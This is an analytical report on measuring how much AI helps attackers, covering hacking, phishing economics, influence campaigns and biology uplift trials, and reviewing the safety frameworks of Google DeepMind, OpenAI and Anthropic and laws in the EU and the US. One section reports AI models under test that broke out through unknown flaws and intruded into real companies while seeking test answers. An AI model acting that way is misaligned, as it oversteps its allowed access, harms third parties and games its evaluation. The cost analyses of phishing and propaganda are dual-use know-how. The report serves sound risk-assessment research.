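Another series measures how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after it becomes public. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, reported an average of 32 days for flaws from 2021 and 2022, and five days for flaws from 2023. Most of that fall came before models could write working exploits on their own, so any estimate of AI's effect has to allow for a trend already under way. The average also covers only flaws known to have been exploited, and an attack that nobody notices for months makes attackers look slower than they were.

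A series of this kind omits zero-days, because attackers exploit them before any fix exists. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. The rate was 11 a month earlier in the year and averaged eight a month in 2025. If zero-days appeared independently at a rate of 11 a month, about 0.2 per cent of months would have 22 or more, so August is unlikely to be an ordinary fluctuation. But one attacker may use several related flaws, which would make high months more common than this calculation assumes, and Google may have highlighted August because it was unusual.

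The rise also has several possible causes. Attackers may be finding more flaws with AI, or defenders may be using AI to notice attacks they once would have missed. Attackers may also be using up exploits they had saved, before defenders can use AI to find and fix the flaws those exploits rely on. In that case, the count would rise for a while and then fall.

Counting published exploits is even less reliable. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. A researcher who counted them all would have greatly overstated what attackers could do.

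### Prices of exploits and stolen access

Prices should reflect changes in cost, because a seller cannot charge $100,000 for something that buyers could make for $1,000. Some exploit brokers publish the prices they offer to researchers, and security companies record what criminals ask for access to hacked networks. If AI makes exploits and break-ins cheaper, competition should push these prices down.

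The price of stolen access depends on demand as well as cost. If AI lets buyers earn more from the access, for example by searching a victim's files faster, they will pay more for it. This could offset the effect of cheaper break-ins, so that the price stayed the same while the number of sales grew. Researchers therefore need to record the number of sales as well as the price, though the number of sales is harder to observe.

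Published prices have other problems. Brokers list what they are willing to pay and criminals advertise what they are asking, so neither source shows actual sale prices. Brokers' lists also mostly cover flaws in popular phones and browsers that government customers want. If the average asking price for access to a company's network falls from $2,000 to $1,000, break-ins may have become cheaper, or sellers may have moved on to smaller companies whose networks were always worth less. Comparing prices for victims of similar size would help separate the two explanations. A growing share of small victims would itself be evidence that attackers were targeting a wider range of companies.

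### Models that broke into real companies during tests

In 2026, several models attacked real organisations while their developers were testing them. OpenAI disclosed the best-known case in July. According to IBM, a combination of OpenAI's models, with their normal safeguards reduced, found an unknown flaw in a piece of software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the test. *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (Bloch, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team eventually detected and stopped the intrusion.

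Hive Systems' *The AI Test That Broke Its Own Rules* notes that models from more than one company reached real organisations that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

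These cases show that the models' hacking skills carry over from tests to at least some real companies, including one whose staff know AI well. A common objection to hacking tests is that their designers build in a route to the goal, but nobody had prepared Hugging Face's systems for an AI model to solve.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. Companies had a reason to investigate and disclose the cases in which a model got in, but nobody has published how many real systems the models tried and failed to enter. Developers also pay for more computing than most criminals can afford, and the disclosures do not give the cost of each intrusion. The models also did not have to make money from what they took. The incidents are therefore evidence that the payoff model's *p* is above zero against real targets, but they provide no estimate of *C* or *V*.

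Safeguards also affected the defence. Forlini reports that Hugging Face first tried to use a closed model to respond to the attack, but the model refused, so the company used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. If uplift were measured only for attackers, the refusal would count as a benefit, even though it slowed down the victim.

### Which measure would have predicted each result

The table compares what the two kinds of measure would have led an analyst to expect.

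| Observation | Task success | Cost and returns |
|---|---|---|
| No surge in phishing in 2023 | Wrong, if based on the quality of emails | Right, if writing was a small part of the cost |
| One hacker breaches about 100 companies for $5,000 | Right that agents could do it | Right that a low success rate could still be cheap |
| One hacktivist breaches at least 14 organisations | Right that one person could do it | Partly right, since labour became cheaper but money was not the aim |
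| Models under test enter real companies | Right | No prediction |
| Exploited zero-days double | Right about the direction | Right about the direction |

Tests of task success are most useful for judging whether an attack has become possible. AISI's results in April 2026 suggested that a model could take over small, poorly defended networks, and RAND's re-test suggested that novices could direct such attacks. Both findings fit the campaigns investigators described later that year, but the tests gave no indication of how many victims there would be.

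Cost-based measures account better for scale. An 8 per cent success rate would look poor in a test report, but it was enough for about 100 breaches because each attempt cost so little. The economic argument also explains why familiar techniques could become more dangerous without improving. There is little direct evidence for or against its most distinctive prediction, that attackers will move to smaller and poorer victims. The best-known victims of the online-shop campaign were large companies, but that may be because journalists are more likely to name companies that readers recognise.

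The comparison is biased toward the cost-based approach in an important way, because its explanation for phishing was made in hindsight. An analyst considering costs in 2022 might have guessed that writing made up half the cost of a phishing campaign, and so also predicted a surge. The approach gives a firm prediction only after someone measures each phase's share of the cost.

Neither approach would have predicted everything in the record. When attackers steal AI access, their attacks cost less than list prices suggest. Attackers also make mistakes, such as those that spoiled the zero-day exploit, so their attacks do less harm than their tools would allow.

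### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of the two measures would start with forecasts from two groups, one shown only success rates and the other only costs and returns. To make their accuracy comparable, both groups would predict the same outcome, such as the number of companies with fewer than 250 employees that suffer ransomware attacks in the next year.

The researchers would also have to account for changes in defence. If a model doubled the number of attempts while better security halved their chance of success, the number of breaches would stay the same. A correct forecast of attempts would then look wrong to anyone counting only breaches. Recording attempts, breaches and losses separately would show which part of a forecast failed.

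Safeguards create a more awkward problem, because a developer that measures a dangerous capability may then restrict the model. In the hacking cases it reviewed, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger protections. In a simple comparison, models that are better at hacking might therefore appear to cause less harm. That would not show that capability does not matter, since the safeguards may have prevented the misuse.

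Reporting can change as well. A new law requiring companies to disclose breaches may double the official count without any increase in attacks. Researchers could reduce this problem by using a source with constant coverage, such as a fixed group of companies that agree to report every incident. They could also compare types of attack that AI affects to different degrees, since a change in reporting rules should affect them all similarly.

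None of the studies and threat reports described so far makes this comparison. Jackson and colleagues propose testing a risk model against past attacks. That would be a useful first step, but people who build such a model already know roughly what happened. SaferAI's ransomware estimates, published in December 2025, are closer to a forecast. Researchers could compare them with later incidents if they obtained reliable counts.

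The comparison would need many outcomes. Suppose the cost-based forecast came closer for 7 out of 10 types of attack. If the two measures were equally good, the cost-based one would still do at least that well about 17 per cent of the time. With 21 out of 30, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent if the results for different types were independent. But a single event, such as the closure of a large criminal marketplace, could affect many types at once, so researchers would probably also need several years of forecasts.

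## Fraud, influence campaigns and biological weapons

Fraud fits the payoff model well because a fraudster wants money, can approach thousands of people and loses little when one ignores him. Propagandists and would-be makers of biological weapons differ in most of these respects, so a cost measure that works for fraud may be of little use for them.

### The profit in a phishing email

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI makes phishing emails tailored to their recipients more profitable. The researchers recruited 101 people around university campuses, told them to expect targeted marketing, and randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of phishing email. For two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each recipient and wrote the email. For one of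 these groups, a person could correct the tool's work before the email was sent.

The table gives the share of recipients who clicked the link and the researchers' estimate of hourly profit, after subtracting what the fraudster could have earned in an ordinary job.

| Email | Clicked | Human time per email | Hourly profit, US wages | Hourly profit, Russian wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes | −$33.10 | −$4.00 |
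| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | −$31.10 | −$2.00 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 minute | $65.70 | $94.80 |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | 4.4 minutes | $7.40 | $36.50 |

The researchers assumed that a successful fraud yields $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one. An AI email is therefore worth about $1.72 on average (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136). Writing and sending it costs five cents and takes a minute of somebody's time. The expert's email is worth about the same but takes half an hour.

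This comparison is unfair to the human experts. They wrote one email and sent it to their whole group of about 25, but the calculation counts 30 minutes for every recipient. Spreading the half hour over the group means the expert makes about $50 an hour at US wages, not far below the AI's rate. Heiding and colleagues reply that a single email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. AI's advantage is therefore its ability to tailor emails to thousands of people, which an experiment with 25 per group could not test.

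Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool would also take 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. A fraudster paying Russian wages would recover that cost after about 10,200 emails. If a current coding agent could build the tool for $1,000, the break-even point would fall to about 630 emails.

The least certain number is the share of clicks that lead to money. The researchers had no data on this for fraud, so they used the rates at which legitimate marketing turns clicks into sales. They considered rates from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent, which put the hourly result for AI alone at US wages between a loss of $11 and a profit of $310. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier paper by Heiding and others, had assumed that AI could research victims at negligible cost. The later experiment measured that cost, but nobody has yet measured how often clicks in a fraud lead to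 money.

Defenders could use the same models to make AI-written phishing unprofitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones. If a filter stopped that share of AI-written emails, attackers would earn slightly less per email than the five cents it costs to produce and send. However, with only 18 legitimate emails tested, the false-alarm rate could still be 15 per cent, and few people would keep a filter that hid that many genuine messages.

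### Why a fraudster may want an implausible message

Herley argued that scammers send far-fetched emails because only the most gullible people reply to them. Whether such an email earns more than a convincing one depends on how much it costs the scammer to handle each reply.

Suppose a fraudster sends a convincing email to a million people and gets 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will each pay $1,000. If handling each reply costs $20 in labour, he collects $10,000, spends $20,000 and loses $10,000. If he sends an absurd email instead, he gets only 50 replies, but eight are from people who will pay. He collects $8,000, spends $1,000 and makes $7,000. A test of persuasive writing would rank the convincing email higher, even though the absurd one is more profitable.

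AI could reverse the ranking by taking over the correspondence. If a model handled each reply for 50 cents, the convincing email would make $9,500 and the absurd one $7,975. The fraudster would no longer need to screen out doubtful victims, so better writing would earn more money.

The same reasoning applies to the phishing experiment, because Heiding and colleagues left out the time needed to turn a click into money. In their middle estimate, one click in 43 leads to a payment. At US wages, a fraudster using the AI tool would lose money if each click took more than about three and a half minutes of follow-up work. At Russian wages, the limit would be about half an hour. Click rates don't measure this work, so evaluators would have to measure it separately to predict fraud.

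### Scam revenue with and without AI tools

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, has compared the income of real scams. According to Investment Executive, the company searched blockchain records for payments from known scammers to sellers of AI tools. Tom's Hardware reports that the scams with such payments took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others, and earned $4,838 a day, compared with $518. Their transaction volume was also nine times as high. If that figure counts payments, the average payment was about the same size in both groups, and the AI-linked scams earned more by taking money from more victims.

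PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* calls AI-enabled scams 4.5 times more profitable, but the ratio matches the revenue figures, which do not subtract what the scammers spent. Large operations are also more likely to buy specialised tools, and might have earned more than others even without them. The method would also count scammers who used free chatbots as working without AI, biasing the ratio downward. Comparing each operation's income before and after its first payment to an AI vendor would give better evidence of cause. Chainalysis sells tracing services to companies and governments, so it benefits from concern about this kind of crime.

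Investment Executive also reports that the average loss per scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. By the break-even argument, cheaper attacks should lead attackers to target poorer victims, which should lower the average loss. Either that had not happened in this kind of fraud, or something else raised the return per victim enough to outweigh it.

### The cost of propaganda

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled what propagandists pay to produce content at scale. Such a calculation centres on the cost of a usable post. Let *h* be the labour cost of writing a post, *r* the labour cost of checking a model-written one, and *u* the share of the model's posts that are usable. If computing costs almost nothing, a usable post costs *h* without the model and *r*/*u* with it.

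Suppose a propagandist pays $1 to have a post written by hand and 25 cents to have a model's post checked. If a quarter of the model's posts are usable, each usable post costs $1 and the propagandist saves nothing. If five out of six are usable, the cost falls to 30 cents. These illustrative prices reproduce Musser's main results that a model starts to save money when roughly 25 per cent of its output is usable and can cut the cost of content by up to 70 per cent.

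Musser also examined whether AI companies could deter propagandists by monitoring how their models are used. Monitoring added little to propagandists' costs once they could use an open model instead. Even states that ran many large campaigns were unlikely to save money by training their own model.

Models now write well enough that a propagandist could skip most of the checking, which would push the saving on content above 70 per cent. The saving on the whole campaign may still be small, because if content makes up 20 per cent of the cost, cheaper content can save at most 20 per cent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Language models had made text almost free, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports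 that OpenAI described one Chinese effort as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

AI has begun to reduce some of the other costs. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also used it to tidy data and write reports on their own work. A model that covers only content costs would not include these savings.

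### Whether cheap output finds an audience

A propagandist gains nothing from cheap posts that people ignore, so he has to find an audience as well as write for it. If he spends $5 to draw one person into a conversation with a chatbot and five cents to run the model for that conversation, a free model would lower his costs by only about 1 per cent.

Influence campaigns can win readers by appearing authoritative. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. A model can write articles for such an institute at almost no cost, but promoters still have to persuade readers to trust the institute.

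The cost per thousand genuine readers would therefore be more useful than the cost per post. The cost of a measured change in opinion would be better still, but is much harder to obtain.

### Biology trials with novices

Measured uplift differs greatly between tests of biological knowledge and work in a laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices only on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and the models often did better alone than with a novice.

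Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. A randomly chosen 77 could use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it.

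With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

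The trial also offers a rare check on expert estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters expected completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. They overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

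One explanation for the weak result is tacit skill, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to watch someone perform a technique. But Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND found that bad advice also played a large part. In a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, 60 people with AI got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 of them ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

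If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same rate as those who did find one, about 25 would have finished that task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But newer models give better advice, so a repeat of the trial could show more uplift.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) disputes that lack of practice offers much protection. It grades skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, carrying out a full procedure takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

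The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, which Hong and colleagues had not expected. But fewer than 7 per cent of either group completed the core sequence, and nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project. A real attacker would have to do all of that, but could practise for longer than eight weeks.

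Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent trial in which a small group of novices planned the reconstruction of a virus on paper. They used either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can already use. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but acknowledged the small sample and one extreme result. Comparing the two models can show which one helps more, but to conclude that neither helps materially, evaluators also need a group without AI or a reliable judgement of whether the plans would work. Reflection did not test the plans in a laboratory.

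### What can replace dollars

Hong and colleagues' results imply that, at roughly 150 hours per participant, the AI group put in about 2,900 hours of labour for each completed core sequence and the other group about 2,300. This comparison means little because the AI group had four successes and the other group five, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Even a precise figure would mislead, because it would include failed attempts only as an expense. A criminal can pay for 100 runs of a hacking agent, but a secret weapons programme cannot hire 77 novices and wait for four to succeed, because any of them might expose it. If each recruit had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, a group of 77 would have about a 2 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with 77 per cent for a group of five. The number of people an attack requires may therefore matter more than their wages.

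A break-even value doesn't help either, since an attacker who wants mass death isn't looking for a return. A cheaper attack would change his behaviour only if lack of money had been stopping him.

The harm also comes almost entirely from rare successes. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 100,000 people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If AI raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected toll rises to 1,000, although the chance that no attack succeeds in a given year is still 99 per cent. The cost of an attempt may not have changed, and past incidents would give almost no warning.

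The probability of completing every step matters most in such a case. If an attack has six independent steps and a group has a 50 per cent chance at each, it completes all six about 1.6 per cent of the time. Raising each chance to 60 per cent triples the overall chance to 4.7 per cent. But if one hands-on step has a 2 per cent chance of success, the overall chance cannot exceed 2 per cent, even if AI makes the other five steps certain. Spending more can get an attacker through a costly phase of hacking, but it may not help an attacker who cannot perform a step in a chain like this one.

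Time and expertise can be measured too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines uplift as the ability to perform complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that could cause at least 100 casualties. It sets minimum and maximum levels of education or experience for test participants and measures how often users succeed with the model's help.

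Anthropic measures how much expertise a model can replace. For its Mythos 5.1 system card, specialists rated the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. They scored the feasibility of the resulting plans separately, so a high rating for help did not imply that a plan would produce a working weapon.

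Such ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Two chemists judged the same model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, so specialists' ratings may overstate what a novice could achieve with it.

### When a cost measure is informative

A cost measure works best when an attacker makes many attempts, because average spending per success then approaches the expected cost. The attacker must also be limited by money, able to buy the skill and labour they lack, and willing to give up when an attack costs more than it brings in. Evaluators need enough successes to estimate the success rate, because a small error in a rate near zero produces a large error in the estimated cost. To predict harm as well as attackers' behaviour, they also need harm to grow roughly in proportion to the number of successes.

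| Condition | Mass fraud | Influence campaigns | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money is the main limit | Largely | For content, less so for attention | Rarely, since skill and secrecy are hard to buy |
| Attacker stops when returns fall short | Yes | Weakly, since the aim is political | No |
| Success rate can be measured | Yes, if researchers follow victims to payment | With difficulty | Only for separate steps |
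| Harm grows with the number of successes | Roughly | Unclear | No, one success can dominate |

Hacking falls on both sides of this divide. A ransomware gang resembles the fraudster, but a state that wants to black out one power network may have a single chance and no interest in profit. For that state, the probability of completing the whole attack undetected and the number of specialists it still needs would tell evaluators more than computing costs.

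## What triggers safeguards in current frameworks and laws

For about seven months in 2025, Google DeepMind used the cost of a cyberattack to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards under its safety framework. The company dropped that measure in September. Most current triggers depend on whether a model can carry out an attack or how much harm could follow.

### Google DeepMind's two cost thresholds

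Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) introduced these levels for several dangers, including hacking. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) set two levels for hacking, both in terms of cost.

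A model reached one level if an attacker could use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on organisations with weak security, for example by automating them. It reached the other if it brought "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" for high-impact attacks.

Google gave economic reasons for both. People with little expertise could already attack weakly defended organisations, but automation would make such attacks much cheaper and possible at scale. Google expected that lower costs could let fairly well-resourced groups carry out high-impact attacks on critical businesses, governments and infrastructure more often. It also thought that defences might improve as models did, so it recommended only moderate protection against model theft.

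A tenfold cut in overall cost is a demanding standard. In the past attacks that Google's security experts surveyed, even reducing the cost of weaponisation to zero would have fallen far short of it.

### From cost to expected harm

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced both cost thresholds with a single level and dropped the separate level for weakly defended organisations. A model reaches the new level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe ...", compared with a world without generative AI.

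Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April and still the latest in July 2026, kept this wording. It raised the recommended security for such a model by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

Google has given no public reason for dropping cost. Version 3.0 lists the dates of earlier versions but does not explain the changes. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says only that the company "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which announced version 2.0, did not explain why the company chose cost.

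One likely motive for the change is that a fall in cost does not show how much harm will follow. Google had acknowledged in version 2.0 that it was unclear how far its capability levels would translate into real harm. The level for easy targets may also have been too low. After the cheap campaign against online shops in late 2026, the old wording would probably have covered several leading models.

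The two measures can give conflicting results in either direction. If AI cuts the cost of attacking a power company from $5 million to $500,000, it meets the tenfold standard of version 2.0. Under version 3.1, evaluators must also estimate how attackers will respond. If attempts rise from two a year to three, and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, expected harm rises by $500 million a year. But if the only groups interested in such an attack could already afford it, expected harm may not rise.

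Suppose AI makes ransomware attacks five times cheaper, which falls short of the tenfold standard. If this leads to 10,000 more successful attacks a year, each costing the victim $1 million, the added harm is $10 billion a year. Google does not say whether many modest attacks can add up to "severe" harm, or how many deaths or dollars in losses count as severe. A reviewer at GovAI, a research institute, similarly criticizes the biological and chemical thresholds in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* for not explaining the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm.

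Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower tier of thresholds for significant harm, with one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade human control, but none for hacking. A model that made small firms much cheaper to attack might therefore trigger no safeguards under the framework, though Google says it also applies safeguards outside it.

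Google judges whether a model is near a threshold using its own tests, expert assessments and, where appropriate, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It has published no pass mark. It also tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power during testing, which reduces the risk of underestimating what an attacker could do by spending more than the evaluators did.

Google's threshold measures a model's effect against a baseline of no generative AI, so it can capture the accumulated effect of many small improvements. When Google decides whether to release a model that has crossed this threshold, it may also consider what other public models can do. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google treats the added risk from its own release as low. The "boiling frog" problem could then return, because each release would add little to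 a risk that has already grown large.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations.

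A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when a user gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's High level has an economic purpose, which is to address the risk that attackers will automate existing attacks and carry out many more of them. But its examples describe tasks that a model can do. A model that cut a gang's costs tenfold while people still directed each attack might qualify, because the wording allows for other ways to remove a bottleneck. However, the threshold doesn't specify how much cheaper an attack must become.

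OpenAI considers cost when it decides which dangers to track. One condition is that attackers could not achieve the same outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. The outcome must also be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. At $100,000 a breach, causing $200 billion of damage would take two million breaches.

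In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites benchmarks and expert-led assessments as evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of browser exploits. Since the model might have seen the flaws in that test during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. In the expert-led work, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. These examples cover few products, so OpenAI needed either judgement or further evidence to conclude that Astra could attack "many" critical systems.

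OpenAI also reports that Astra used far fewer tokens than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This can make each exploit cheaper, but the definition of Critical doesn't include cost. A model that needed $1 million of computing per exploit would qualify, as would one that needed $1,000. Critical is also the highest level, so a later model that does the same work for less money crosses no further threshold. This happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy much more cheaply than its predecessor.

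OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since, and it assessed Astra using the 2025 definition of Critical.

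A threshold based on hardened targets also has to be updated as defences change, because a system that counts as hardened one year may be easy to attack the next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, notes that clear thresholds are hard to set because people keep finding new flaws and fixing old ones.

### Anthropic's policy

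Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, does not list hacking in its table of thresholds. The table covers two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking could still matter under the automated research threshold, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

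Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to organisations it has verified, even though it has not published a threshold for adding safeguards against hacking. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what ability, cost or expected harm would lead it to add such safeguards again.

Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it relies on reasoned arguments in Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. The reports combine test results with an assessment of the safeguards and the remaining risk. Estimates of attackers' costs could be part of such an argument, but Anthropic's policy does not require them. If Anthropic relies heavily on the fact that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

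The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is close to the idea of attacker scarcity. A model reaches it if it can replace the "scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic (2026) says it revised this threshold in May to match the danger more closely. Money alone does not provide the expertise, since the team in Anthropic's example has millions of dollars and still lacks the specialist.

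### Cost thresholds for automated AI research

Google and Anthropic still compare costs when judging whether AI can replace their own researchers. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind sets one threshold at a model that can do the work of any of its teams that work on improving AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for up to $5 billion would presumably qualify. AI can also meet Anthropic's threshold by sharply accelerating the field's progress, whatever the cost.

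In both cases, the company asks whether the model can do the work and then whether the price is low enough to matter. A model that could replace a researcher only at a hundred times the researcher's salary would not qualify. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking has no price condition.

The companies do not explain why they use cost here but not for hacking. One reason may be that they know what their own staff and computers cost but have to estimate what a criminal group pays. Google also says it does not expect others to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a good guide. It makes no such assumption about attackers, who may work harder than evaluators to bring out a model's abilities.

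### Laws in Europe and the United States

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These laws rely heavily on developers to set their own thresholds.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories must assess the risk that their models enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by "significantly lowering barriers to entry" for attackers, which is close to a cost measure, and by significantly increasing the impact attackers can have.

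Signatories must then define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk or other measures. A developer could therefore use attack costs in its tiers, but the Code does not require this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes tiers for "cyber offense" alongside other risks. According to the GovAI reviewer, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate frameworks to meet their obligations in California and the EU, while Google did not. Anthropic may therefore have legal duties related to hacking even though its scaling policy does not cover it.

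California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they address that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A hacking incident counts only if the model also acts without meaningful human oversight.

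Both conditions exclude attacks that the economic argument predicts. If cheaper hacking led to 10,000 unrelated breaches costing $100,000 each, the damage would total $1 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. A billion-dollar attack might also fall outside the hacking provision if a gang directed the model through each step, even if the attack would have been too expensive without AI.

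The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a government evaluation programme before release. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of their hacking ability. This threshold is easy to check, but a model trained more efficiently could fall below it and still make attacks much cheaper.

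### Task success, attacker cost or expected harm

The table classifies each trigger for hacking by what evaluators would have to establish.

| Trigger | What it depends on | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0, replaced in 2025 | Much cheaper attacks | Attacker cost |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Additional severe harm | Expected harm |
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks | Mainly task success, with attacker cost as part of the purpose |
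| OpenAI, Critical | Unaided attacks on hardened systems | Task success |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | No threshold for hacking | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Lower barriers or greater impact, with tiers based on capability | All three |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Expected harm |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Computing used in training | None of the three |

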